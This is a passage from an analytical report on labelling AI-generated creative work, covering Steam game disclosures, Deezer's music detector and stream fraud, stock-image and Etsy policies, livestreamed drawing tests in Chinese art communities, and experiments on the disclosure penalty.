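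Valve could run a cleaner test by moving the disclosure to the top of the page for a random half of visitors and leaving it where it is for the rest. Everyone would still have access to the information, and any difference in purchases would come from its prominence. Outside researchers can sell the same game with and without a label, much like the experiment, described later, in which buyers paid for AI-designed games. To measure under-declaration, they would need a sample of successful games without labels and developers willing to share their working files.

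### When honesty pays

By the inequality in the first section, a developer is better off disclosing AI use once the chance of detection exceeds L / F, where L is the revenue lost by labelling the game and F is the loss from getting caught.

For a weak game, that threshold is low. Fragwyz estimates that the median game with any reviews earns about $300. Game Oracle found no loss for weak games, which would make L zero and honesty worthwhile at any risk of getting caught. If the label instead reduced revenue by 5%, L would be $15. If Valve removed a game whose developer had lied, F would be the whole $300, and honesty would be worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeded 5%.

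Suppose a strong game would earn $200,000 without an AI label and 53% less with one. Disclosing AI use would then lose the developer $106,000. Hiding it would lose the developer at most $200,000, if Valve found out on the first day and removed the game. The chance of detection would therefore have to exceed 53% for disclosure to be the more profitable choice.

Valve is unlikely to detect concealed AI use on the first day, and the later it does, the less the developer loses. If 60% of the game's revenue arrives in the first month and Valve then removes the game, the developer loses the remaining $80,000, which is less than disclosure would have cost. If Valve only makes the developer add the label, the loss is 53% of $80,000, or $42,400. Under these assumptions, concealment would be more profitable than disclosure even if Valve caught every developer who tried it after a month.

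| Strong game, $200,000 without a label | Cost of getting caught (F) | Honesty pays if the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Removal on the first day | $200,000 | 53% |
| Removal after a month | $80,000 | Never |
| Label added after a month | $42,400 | Never |
| Removal on the first day, plus $800,000 in lost sales of other games | $1,000,000 | 11% |

The calculation is a worst case because it attributes the full 53% to the label. A developer who has already used AI cannot undo its effect on the game, so the only relevant loss is the sales that the notice itself drives away. If the notice drove away 20% of sales, L would be $40,000. Disclosing would then be more profitable than not disclosing if the chance of detection were above 20%, assuming detection on the first day, or above 50%, assuming detection took a month.

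The chance of detection is probably also higher for a strong game, because thousands of players look at its art and journalists write about what they find. A game with ten players gets far less scrutiny. Even in a strong game, players can miss some AI use, since an AI-written line of dialogue is harder to spot than a hand with six fingers. Big studios also have more to lose than one game's revenue, as the last row of the table shows, which may be why several of the biggest releases carry the label despite the apparent cost.

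If smaller studios with promising games conceal their AI use while weak developers admit it, the label will become a sign of a weak game. Shoppers would then have better reason to avoid labelled games, and the next promising studio would have more to lose by disclosing its AI use. Valve could slow this by checking the best-selling unlabelled games shortly after launch. There are few of them, they earn most of the money, and their developers have the strongest motive to hide AI use.

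### Sweeney's objection

Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, wants game stores to drop AI labels. In November 2025 he argued that the labels made no sense because AI would be involved in nearly all future production. By June 2026 he was calling Steam's disclosure rule "really irresponsible" and saying that it gave developers a "Scarlet Letter of AI", as Koselke reported in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* (2026). PC Gamer found no comparable disclosure on Epic's own store in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index.

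The composer Joris de Man replied that players have a right to know. The game developer Mike Bithell called the argument that customers should have less information "a wild stance". GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move* reports on other developers who support the rule.

Valve's rewrite answered part of Sweeney's argument. A label for coding assistants would be useless if nearly every studio uses one, and Valve no longer asks for it. The label now covers what players see and hear. It is not yet universal, since 47% of November's new games did not carry it, although some of their developers may be lying.

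Sweeney's claim that the label hurts developers is plausible, and Game Oracle's result is the best evidence for it. But lost sales alone do not make a label unfair. If players dislike AI art and the label helps them avoid it, the developer loses sales because customers are getting what they want. The harm is harder to defend when players overreact, for example by assuming that AI made an entire game when the developer used it for one texture. Neither sales study can show how often that happens, since both treated all disclosures as the same. The label also helps developers who did not use AI. They paid artists and actors for work that a rival could generate cheaply, and without a label they would find it harder to charge more for it.

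## Music streaming: labels from a detector and credits from the uploader

Valve relies on developers to disclose that they used AI. Deezer, a music streaming service based in Paris, runs a detector on the recordings it receives and tags the albums the detector flags, whatever the uploader says. Spotify and Apple Music show credits that record companies and distributors supply.

### One album's route through Deezer

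Suppose someone uses Suno, a service that generates complete songs from a written request, to make an album of relaxing piano music and wants to earn royalties from it on Deezer. Deezer takes music only from record companies and distributors, so the uploader needs a distributor to deliver the album. Deezer's detector then checks the audio, and if it classes the music as fully AI-generated, Deezer tags the album "AI-generated content". Lindsey Gamble's *Deezer Becomes First Music Streaming Platform to Label Fully AI-Generated Music* quotes the warning that has accompanied the tag since June 2025: "Some tracks on this album may have been created using artificial intelligence."

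The warning does not identify the tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says the company tags whole albums to reduce errors, but does not explain how this works. If Deezer tags an album only after the detector flags several tracks, one mistaken flag won't get an album tagged. If one flag is enough, a ten-track album made by humans is about ten times as likely as a single to be tagged by mistake. Most tagged albums are too short for much cross-checking between tracks. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports 42 million flagged tracks and 14 million tagged albums, or about three tracks per album.

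Deezer also removes flagged tracks from its automatic recommendations and keeps them out of its editors' playlists. Listeners can still find the piano album by searching for it. In October 2026 Deezer announced a setting that will let users hide AI-generated tracks, albums and the related artists from search results. It is due before the end of the year.

The album still earns royalties when real people play it. Deezer withholds payment only for streams it identifies as fraudulent, such as plays by bots. *Deezer's AI Music Policy* (2026), published by the distributor iMusician, wrongly reports that Deezer demonetised 85% of AI tracks; the figure refers to streams. Tidal, a smaller rival, pays nothing for AI songs, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026). Deezer announced in July 2026 that it would also delete AI tracks that fraudsters had used or that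 nobody had played for six months.

### Half of the deliveries, a sliver of the listening

Since January 2025, Deezer has counted the AI tracks it receives. The figures below come from Deezer's announcements, The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), the Associated Press's *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*, and iMusician.

| | AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries |
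|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| June 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

These figures imply that, excluding AI tracks, Deezer received about 91,000 tracks a day in April 2025, 94,000 in January 2026 and roughly 90,000 in June. AI tracks therefore account for nearly all the growth in daily uploads, much as games with an AI disclosure do on Steam.

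AI tracks make up half of all deliveries but only 1% to 3% of streams. Streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of old hits, so new human music also gets a small share. The AI share of streams has grown since November 2025, when Deezer (2025) put it at about 0.5%.

Many of those streams are fake. Most services divide a shared pool of money among musicians in proportion to their streams. If $1 million covers 100 million genuine streams, each stream earns one cent. A fraudster whose bots add two million plays collects about $19,600, and every real musician's income falls by about 2%. Generated songs suit this fraud because the bots can spread their plays over thousands of tracks, so that none looks suspiciously popular. Deezer removes the fake streams it finds before dividing the money. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Deezer also pays much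 less for a user's plays after the first 1,000, so a single bot account cannot earn much.

Deezer (2026) reports that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, "depending on the month", so 85% is the figure for the worst month. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, those fraudulent streams would be 2.55% of all streams, less than a third of the 8%. Most fraudulent streams on Deezer must therefore have been of music that the detector had not flagged. On the same assumptions, genuine streams of AI tracks would be only 0.45% of all streams.

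### What the detector picks up

A typical song generator has two main parts. One composes the music in a compressed form, and the other, the decoder, turns it into sound. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), from Deezer's research department, looked for traces of the decoder and ignored the composition.

Researchers took 25,000 real recordings and ran each through nine versions of the software that music generators use to compress and rebuild sound. The copies had the same tunes and file quality as the originals, so the detector could not succeed by learning, for example, that AI songs are mostly pop. The best version of the detector classified 99.8% of the test audio correctly. It also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 clips from MusicGen, a complete generator whose decoder was among those it was trained on.

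*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI music generators leave detectable traces in their audio. A generator's decoder expands compressed input into full audio by repeating the same mathematical steps, which leave faint peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. The decoder's design determines where the peaks fall, whatever music the company trained it on. Songs from version 5 of Suno have peaks near 8 and 11.2 kHz, among other frequencies. An earlier Deezer method averages a song's frequencies over time, subtracts the smooth background and checks whether the remaining peaks match a known pattern. Deezer describes its commercial detector in similar terms but keeps the details private.

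### Altered songs and unfamiliar generators

Uploaders can disturb these traces with free audio software. The detector caught over 99% of test tracks from the two most realistic families of decoder, but only 1% to 3% after Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to two semitones. Saving the tracks in a low-quality format also hid many of them, but changing the balance of bass and treble or adding echo made little difference. A detector trained on one family of decoders missed almost all tracks from the others.

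In all these alteration tests, the detector still classified more than 99% of the human recordings correctly. It seems to detect familiar traces of AI generation and classify everything else as human. Altering an AI song can therefore hide it, but similar changes to a human recording do not usually cause a false flag. Retraining the detector on altered songs restored its accuracy, but the researchers expect new alterations and generators to keep appearing. They compare detectors to antivirus software, which needs regular updates.

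Dugelay and colleagues found a more lasting way to handle speed changes, which are common on TikTok. Playing a song 25% faster multiplies every frequency by 1.25, so peaks at 8 and 11.2 kHz move to 10 and 14 kHz, but the ratio between them is still 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, the pattern moves sideways without changing shape. The new detector slides a stored pattern along the scale until it lines up with the song's peaks, which also shows how much the uploader changed the speed.

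The new detector scored 0.986 on speeded-up and slowed-down Suno tracks, measured by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed AI songs and false flags. The older method scored 0.675, even after training on similar tracks. On pitch-shifted Suno songs, the new detector scored only 0.279, partly because its cut-off did not suit them. It also cannot recognise generators it has not learned.

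Deezer reports "significant progress" in detecting unfamiliar generators but gives no figures. Altered songs also fool detectors other than Deezer's. Dugelay and colleagues cite tests by Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) of detectors including a commercial one from IRCAM Amplify. In those tests, simply resampling the audio, which changes how many measurements per second the file stores, reversed the verdict on a large share of AI songs.

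### How often a tag is right

Deezer says its detector misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 of each a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. The announcement doesn't describe the test behind these rates. Confirming such a low false positive rate would require a large test. Dugelay and colleagues used 5,000 human tracks. A detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would average half an error on that many tracks, so a test of that size could not distinguish it from one several times worse.

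The formula in the first section shows how far to trust a flag. It needs the hit rate (99.8%), the false positive rate (assumed here to be 0.01%, the most that Deezer admits to) and the AI share of the music. For new uploads, of which about half are AI-generated:

(0.998 × 0.5) / (0.998 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 0.5) = 99.99%

In an older part of the catalogue, perhaps only one track in 1,000 is AI-generated:

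(0.998 × 0.001) / (0.998 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.999) = 91%

The same detector goes from almost never wrong to wrong about one time in eleven. A higher false positive rate would matter far more in the older catalogue:

| False positive rate | Correct flags, new uploads | Correct flags, older catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |

Deezer may already be checking older music. It flagged 13.4 million tracks in 2025, and even at 90,000 a day it would have received only about 22 million more by the end of August 2026. That leaves over six million of the 42 million unexplained. Recordings that Deezer received before song generators existed would make a good public test of its detector, as web pages from before 2022 did for text detectors.

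### What a wrong tag costs a musician

A musician wrongly tagged as AI on Deezer loses recommendations and playlist places, which are how unknown artists find listeners. Once the switch arrives, they will also disappear from some users' search results. If nobody then plays the track for six months, Deezer would delete it under its new rule for AI tracks.

Errors probably affect some musicians more than others. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that four detectors from companies other than Deezer wrongly flag electronic music most often, including tracks from the 1980s. Drum machines, synthesisers and altered vocals seem to trigger them. The article gives no error rates, and Deezer's detector may behave differently. But if electronic music made up a tenth of human uploads and received all the false flags, an overall rate of one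 in 10,000 would mean a rate of one in 1,000 for electronic music. Electronic musicians also risk losing fans, since listeners may believe a false tag.

One musician's account suggests that distributors and platforms can each refer an artist who disputes an AI label to the other. In *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*, Elias describes recording Tuvan throat singing without effects and using AI only for technical processing. A distributor flagged the songs as AI-generated, which kept them off the music shop Bandcamp and out of some of YouTube's earning schemes. Elias quotes Deezer as directing questions about labelling to the distributor, while iMusician's staff replied that the platforms make the final decision. The account is unconfirmed, and Elias did use some AI, so the flag might have been partly right.

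Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work for Deezer, advise companies not to act on a detector's score alone. They want a person to review each case because a false flag can irreparably harm a musician. Deezer, however, automatically removes flagged songs from recommendations. A fair appeal would let the musician submit project files and separate recordings of each instrument, much as an accused novelist can submit drafts. The reviewer could also check whether the peaks in the recording match those of a known generator.

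### Credits from the uploader

Record companies and distributors send song details to streaming services in formats set by DDEX, a standards body for the music industry. These formats now include AI credits, which serve the same purpose as the ONIX codes for audiobook narrators. According to Jack Righteous' *Apple Music Rejecting AI Music?*, the distributor DistroKid collects AI credits for lyrics, vocals, instrumental performance and composition. DistroKid says Spotify and Apple Music currently show these credits.

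A musician who sings over a generated backing track can therefore credit AI for the instruments and keep the credit for the singing. Deezer's tag has no such middle setting, because it covers only music that the detector classes as fully AI-generated. The two methods would treat these songs differently:

| Song | Deezer's detector | Honest credits |
|---|---|---|
| Generated entirely by Suno | Probably flags it | AI for everything |
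| The same song with its pitch shifted | May miss it | AI for everything |
| Chatbot's lyrics, human singer and band | Finds nothing in the sound | AI for lyrics |
| Human singer, generated backing | Uncertain | AI for instruments |

Detectors may eventually handle the last case. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) and *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) both work on stems, the separate layers of a recording such as drums or vocals. No audio detector could handle the third case, because a person sang the words.

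Credits are more precise than detector labels, but they rely on uploaders to declare their own use of AI. iMusician describes Apple Music as encouraging disclosure and Spotify as still working towards more transparency. If a song has no AI credit, a listener cannot tell whether the musician used no AI, skipped the question or lied. Distributors' rules can discourage disclosure. Jack Righteous reports that TuneCore accepts AI music only from tools trained only on licensed recordings, so musicians who disclose using another tool could lose the whole release. Fraudsters who stream their songs with bots would lose no listeners by adding an AI credit, but it could invite a closer look at their streams.

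The two systems also overlap. iMusician can send a platform one of three tags ("no AI", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated"), but its staff told Elias that a platform's own detector overrides these tags. If the credits list no AI but the detector finds a generator's pattern, the platform could ask the musician for project files before tagging the album.

### Bandcamp's ban

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, bans AI-generated music. Boisvert dates the ban to June 2026, but Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) date it to January in their book *Dream Machine*, which is itself dated 21 May. In November, Boisvert described the ban as still in force.

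For fans who want only human music, a ban that worked would be simpler than any label. But a ban also gives musicians who use AI a strong reason to hide it, as Audible's rule against unauthorised synthetic narration does. A false flag also does more harm under a ban than on Deezer, because a wrongly accused musician is excluded from the shop entirely, whereas on Deezer they lose only recommendations.

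### What listeners say and what they have saved

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer in 2025 and again in 2026. In the first survey, people heard two AI songs and one human song and had to say which were fully AI-generated. Deezer's headline was that 97% failed. If failing meant getting at least one song wrong, people guessing by coin toss would have failed 87.5% of the time. By that measure, listeners did worse than chance, perhaps because they tended to take AI songs for human ones, or because the test counted "don't know" as a failure. The result of a three-song test also depends heavily on which songs the researchers pick.

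In both years' surveys, 80% of respondents wanted labels on fully AI-generated music. In the second, reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 80% also wanted labels on AI-assisted music, which Deezer's own tag does not cover. The answers also suggest that people care how a musician uses AI. While 54% found it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. Separate credits suit those preferences better than a single tag.

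Listeners can want AI-generated music labelled without wanting to avoid it. In 2025, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated songs, and 41% said so in 2026. Also in 2026, 61% said they would listen to such a song at least once out of curiosity. People may also say they want a label and then ignore it.

In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But Deezer's account data show that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that October had saved at least one such track. In June the figure was 43% (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms*). If the new subscribers were typical of the people surveyed, at least 31% of users were wrong about their own playlists.

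Even a small share of AI music could produce the 57% figure. If each person had saved 500 tracks and AI songs were spread evenly, a share of 0.17% would be enough. The figure also gives a rough check on the detector. With a false positive rate of 1%, nearly every collection of that size would contain a flagged track, yet 43% contained none. Unless most people had saved far fewer songs, the detector's false positive rate on the music people save must be well below 1%.

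Deezer has a commercial interest in all these numbers. It has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and its sales page, *Detect AI music*, cites the 97% result as a reason to buy. Billboard uses the detector to identify AI songs in its charts, and a Hungarian performers' rights organisation has bought a licence. Deezer also offers a free tool that checks playlists on about 20 streaming services, which may persuade some users of those services to switch to Deezer. The figures may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot check the account data or the commercial detector's error rates.

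### Tag or demotion?

VICE credits Deezer's "detection and labeling measures" with keeping people away from AI music. Deezer attributes the music's low share of streams to leaving AI tracks out of recommendations and playlists. Neither presents listening data that separate the two effects, and a label can't put off listeners who never come across the song. Much of the music might have had few listeners anyway, since people uploaded it for bots to play.

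Deezer probably has the data to test whether the tag itself changes how often people play AI albums. It started using its detector in January 2025 and added the tag that June. If it was already leaving AI albums out of recommendations in the spring, it could compare genuine plays before and after the tag appeared, much like the comparison of reviews suggested for late labels on Steam. Publicity around the tag's launch could distort the result, so a cleaner test would hide the tag from a random half of users while keeping the albums out of everyone's recommendations.

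The people who turn on the new switch will be those who already dislike AI music, so their listening cannot show how a tag affects everyone else. But the share of subscribers who use it will show how many of the 41% who say they want a filter care enough to change a setting.

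## Pictures: commissions, handmade goods and stock libraries

Adobe Stock, a stock library where businesses pay to use ready-made pictures, lets buyers include or exclude AI images when they search. Deezer has promised its listeners a similar filter. Some other stock libraries refuse AI images from contributors. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, allows sellers to offer AI art if they disclose it. A client who commissions a picture can ask for sketches or watch the artist draw to check how it was made.

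### A tick box at Adobe, a refusal at Shutterstock

Adobe (2022) announced on 5 December 2022 that it had begun accepting labelled AI illustrations. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, last updated in June 2026, require contributors to tick "Created using generative AI tools" for anything they make with a generator. A photographer who edits a real photograph with AI must also tick the box if the tool added or changed the main subject. Adding a dog to a beach scene requires the label, but extending the sky or erasing a passer-by does not.

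Most platforms make similar exceptions. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) looked at social media platforms' rules and found only two platforms, OnlyFans and the free picture site Pixabay, that require users to disclose all AI content.

Adobe may remove the images or close the account of a contributor who breaks its rules, but its filter for excluding AI images still misses some. Contributors originally had to write "generative AI" in an image's title and keywords. Adobe later added a flag to correctly marked images, and the filter uses that flag. A forum volunteer explains in *GenAI asset in search results despite exclude generative AI filter* that an early image has no flag if its contributor forgot those words, so it appears even when a buyer excludes AI.

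The filter covers a large part of the library. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that the photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023 and 313 million in April 2025, when there were 342 million other images. AI images therefore made up 48% of the library, a share Adobe disputes. Contributors sometimes waited more than two months for Adobe to publish new images. In May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits that depend partly on a contributor's past sales and acceptance rate.

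For a few days in January 2025, some Adobe Stock buyers found the filter already set to exclude AI images. In the thread *ATTENTION! Starting today, Adobe Stock hides AI images for customers BY DEFAULT!* ('NO-AI' NOT ALLOWED, 2025), one seller of AI images predicted much lower sales. An Adobe employee replied that the company periodically tests features on a subset of customers, and a volunteer said that Adobe had reversed the change. If Adobe chose the subset at random, it has good evidence of how much a default filter reduces AI sales, but the employee gave no results.

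Shutterstock's *Content policy updates* bar contributors from submitting AI-generated images. Shutterstock's *Why was my content rejected as non-licensable content?* explains that AI models draw on many artists' work, so no individual can own the output. Yet Shutterstock adds pictures that customers make with its own AI generator to the collection it licenses. It says it trained the generator on licensed images and compensates the artists. The ban therefore protects Shutterstock's legal position but does not keep AI-generated images out of the collection.

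Pond5, which Shutterstock owns, and DepositPhotos also refuse AI uploads. MotionElements' *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* allows AI work but requires contributors to keep it in a separate account. A buyer could then judge a whole portfolio at once, though the library still relies on contributors to use the right account.

### What happened when a library let AI images in

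*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large, unnamed stock library that announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images. The library kept its ban on AI images of real brands, so the researchers could compare ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with brand names, such as Starbucks, before and after the change. This is similar to the comparison suggested for late labels on Steam. The brand names show roughly what would have happened if the library had not admitted AI images. The data covered 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms.

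Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates:

| Effect of admitting AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Total sales rose, so buyers evidently wanted some of the AI images. Artists who worked without AI lost sales, and many stopped contributing. Together, the estimates imply that those who remained each made about 20% more images for roughly the same sales. Some of that increase may be due to less productive artists leaving.

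Uploads under ordinary terms had already fallen by 11% in the first six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect. Some artists apparently left because they expected competition from AI.

These estimates have two weaknesses. Goldberg and Lam could not see sales directly, so they checked whether each image had ever sold, and 73% had not. Artists may also have switched from making images of tennis balls to images of branded coffee cups, which would raise output in the comparison group and exaggerate the losses elsewhere. Goldberg and Lam got largely similar results with another comparison designed to reduce this problem.

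The study measures the effect of admitting labelled AI images, but it cannot isolate the label's effect, because the library required one on every AI image. Goldberg and Lam find that human-made output fell somewhat less for pictures of people. They suggest this is because such pictures need a signed release from the person shown, which is harder to obtain for an AI-generated face. A photographer with a release can offer buyers legal certainty that is hard to match with an AI-generated image.

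Goldberg and Lam trust the labels because the library screens uploads and removes every image belonging to a contributor it catches lying. Suppose a contributor earns $2,000 a year from existing images and could earn an extra $50 by leaving the label off a new batch. By the inequality in the first section, the contributor does better financially by labelling the batch if the chance of getting caught exceeds $50 / $2,000, or 2.5%. For a newcomer with $100 of earnings to lose, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The library charges the same price for every image, labelled or not, but contributors still have a reason to hide AI use because buyers can filter by label.

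Human artists also posted less on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing anime-style art. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists after the NovelAI image generator launched in October 2022. Comics need characters who look the same in every panel, and the generator was poor at this. AI works soon made up 22% of illustrations but only 4% of comics. Illustrators who did not use AI reduced their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to commercial sites reduced theirs by 14.3%.

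Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, and artists cut back most where AI users had posted the most pictures of the same characters. These losses occurred even though Pixiv asks uploaders to declare AI use and runs a detector to catch false answers. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human and AI work, which would stop AI pictures from drawing attention away from human ones in the same search.

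Buyers can also generate pictures themselves, and labels in a stock library cannot help photographers whose customers have stopped visiting it. A forum post by Pieter12, in *Adobe's AI tool is destroying its own stock photo business*, quotes Adobe's David Wadhwani telling investors in 2026 that the company's traditional stock business "saw a steeper decline than we expected". The rise in sales that Goldberg found may therefore not last.

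### Etsy's four categories

Since 2024, Etsy has required sellers to classify each item as made, designed, sourced or handpicked by the seller. Entrepreneur reports that Etsy allows AI art if sellers are transparent about it and removes items that break its rules. ComplianceShield, which sells software for checking listings, says that sellers of AI art should choose "Designed by" and disclose the use of AI in the description.

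Etsy's categories separate making an object from designing it, but the category alone is a poor AI label. An illustrator who sells factory-printed copies of a hand-drawn picture counts as its designer, as does the seller of an AI picture, so shoppers have to read the description to tell the two apart. AI pictures also blur the distinction between making and designing, because the seller may have done little of either.

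The evidence on compliance consists of sellers' complaints. Shopifreaks' *Etsy sellers flee over AI-generated listings and unenforced disclosure rules* (2026) summarises a WIRED report in which sellers said that Etsy did not enforce disclosure. An Etsy executive replied that enforcement is complex. Jeweller's *Etsy facing long-term headache because of AI* reports complaints about both undisclosed AI listings and wrongly flagged originals. Neither article counts the undisclosed listings.

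The sellers' losses do not show how well the rule works either. A Colorado artist who painted pet portraits made $40,000 on Etsy in 2021, but sales fell by 30% in 2022 and by half the next year, before the 2024 rule. The artist blamed cheaper AI portraits that ranked higher in search, and a label would not change their price or rank. It would help only with shoppers who wanted a painting and did not realise a picture was AI-generated.

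### Drawing live to answer an accusation

Some Chinese art communities test artists suspected of using AI through an "AI duidu", or livestreamed drawing bet. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part in one. Eleven had accused an artist, five had acted as intermediaries and three had faced an accusation, with two people filling two roles. The interviewees' community mostly commissions anime-style characters and strongly discourages AI.

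An accusation usually starts with details in the picture, such as extra fingers, contradictory lighting or a braided chain that stops halfway. An artist who accepts a challenge to draw live on a stream often stakes two or three times the price of a commission, as does the accuser, and an intermediary holds the money. The accuser typically reveals the subject only once the stream has started, so the artist can't prepare an AI picture to copy. Some streams show only the screen, while stricter ones also film the artist's hands and desk. Streams normally last two hours, though some have lasted all night.

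Recognised artists and experienced clients then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. Voters may have to show a platform's certification or receipts for past commissions. They check whether the disputed work shows the artist's usual way of building up a sketch, choosing colours and handling difficult details. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist.

Older forms of proof have lost credibility. Artists suspected of using AI once published recordings of themselves working or shared layer files, which keep the parts of a digital picture separate. Participants now believe that AI can fake a recording. A layer file can also count against an artist if a polished detail has no rough drawing beneath it.

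Accused artists rarely clear themselves. None did in the cases participants described, which include ten wins for accusers, eight cancellations and two unfinished bets, though some may be counted twice. One participant guessed that "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves, but nobody knows how many have tried. Accusers may mostly challenge artists whose work has obvious faults. The researchers interviewed few accused artists, so they may have missed cases that ended in the artist's favour.

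A high conviction rate does not show that the voters are right, since nobody can check their verdicts against the truth. The stream tests whether the artist could have drawn the disputed picture. An artist who lacks the skill will probably fail, but a skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass, and an innocent artist can fail because of nerves. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, while viewers mocked the early stages. Another finished the drawing by hand, wrongly believing that this was enough to win, and lost.

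Artists who lose a bet face blacklists and public warnings, and some lose their platform certification. Even a cancelled bet can do harm. One accused artist reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case. Refusing to bet looks like guilt, though one accuser pointed out that many artists are socially anxious. Intermediaries have no formal qualifications, and one ran off with the money. Most participants still valued the practice, mainly as a deterrent, because they saw no better way to settle a dispute. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12,500 people correctly identified AI images only about 62% of the time, so inspecting the finished picture would not reliably settle a dispute.

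### When proof of process can replace a label

A client can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing with the artist, before the work starts, on what evidence the artist will provide. The artist could send a rough sketch, then a line drawing, then the layered file, and let the client ask for changes at each stage. A generator can imitate these stages, so a client who is paying a lot might ask for a short video call while the artist draws. This adds little work because the client and artist are already discussing the picture, and the artist doesn't have to prove anything to hundreds of strangers.

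Buyers of books and music have fewer such opportunities, because most arrive after the work is finished. A live test would also show less. A novelist can write only a few pages in the two hours it can take an artist to complete a picture. A musician who plays a song live shows that they can perform it, but not that they composed it.

The same method would be very expensive for a shop the size of Etsy. Etsy's *2024 Transparency Report* gives totals of more than 100 million items and about 5.6 million active sellers. If one employee works 2,000 hours a year, a single round of checks would need:

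| Check | Hours | Employees for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on every listing | 16.7 million | 8,300 |
| Two-hour live session with every seller | 11.2 million | 5,600 |
| Two-hour live session with 1% of sellers | 112,000 | 56 |

Etsy could afford the last of these, but random checks on 1% of sellers a year would deter few people. Even if the checks always detected hidden AI use, a seller who gained $1,000 a year by hiding it would have to lose more than $100,000 when caught for the deception to be unprofitable on average. Checks would deter more sellers if Etsy focused on those who charge high prices for work they describe as handmade. If it checked one in five of those sellers each year, a loss of just over $5,000 would be enough.

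Checking sellers instead of listings saves labour because one session can cover many pictures. LeeYouk proposes a similar system for social media that combines the creator's description of how they made a post, automated detection and the creator's reputation. But a seller can pass a live test and use AI the next day, or fail and open a new account. The shop would need to verify identities, as the Authors Guild does, and repeat some of the checks.

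A voluntary badge would put the cost on the sellers who expect to benefit. If a two-hour session cost $60, a painter who sells $200 portraits could recover the fee with one extra sale, while someone selling $5 downloads would need at least 12. Stock contributors earn even less per use. In an example from Goldberg and Lam, an artist receives $1 a month for each image a subscriber uses. A stock library could therefore afford live checks only for contributors with large, steady sales, and would still have to rely on declarations and detectors for most of its images.

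## Experiments on whether a label changes what people like and pay

No shop described so far has published a test that offered the same work for sale with and without an AI label. Comparing sales of labelled and unlabelled games, novels and pictures can't isolate the label's effect, because the works also differ in quality, budget and audience. Researchers have run such tests on a smaller scale, mostly with people who take part online for a few dollars. Everyone gets the same story, song or picture, but only a randomly chosen group is told that an AI made it. With enough participants, a difference between the groups can be attributed to the label. The fall in rating, price or sales that the label causes is called the disclosure penalty. Experiments have repeatedly found it in ratings, but it has been much harder to find in what people pay.

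### Ratings of the same work

In an early experiment that Dibia cites, 565 participants liked identical paintings less, and rated them less beautiful, novel and meaningful, when researchers presented them as "AI-generated" instead of "human-created". In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) review similar results, including one from an art fair and one from participants who said they could not tell the two kinds of work apart.

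The largest body of evidence concerns creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants each read and rated a poem or a piece of prose. Some believed a person had written it, and others believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. Disclosing AI use lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

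ChatGPT wrote the samples in every experiment but the last, for which the researchers used five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022. The 1,572 readers still found the stories less appealing if they believed an AI had written them, so weak AI prose cannot be the whole explanation.

The paper's *Online Appendix* describes many attempts to shrink the penalty, none of which worked reliably. The researchers changed the narrator from "I" to "she", replaced human characters with aliens, and had participants read articles about AI's emotional abilities. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment but not in the next. Giving the AI a name and a face increased the penalty once but not in two repeats.

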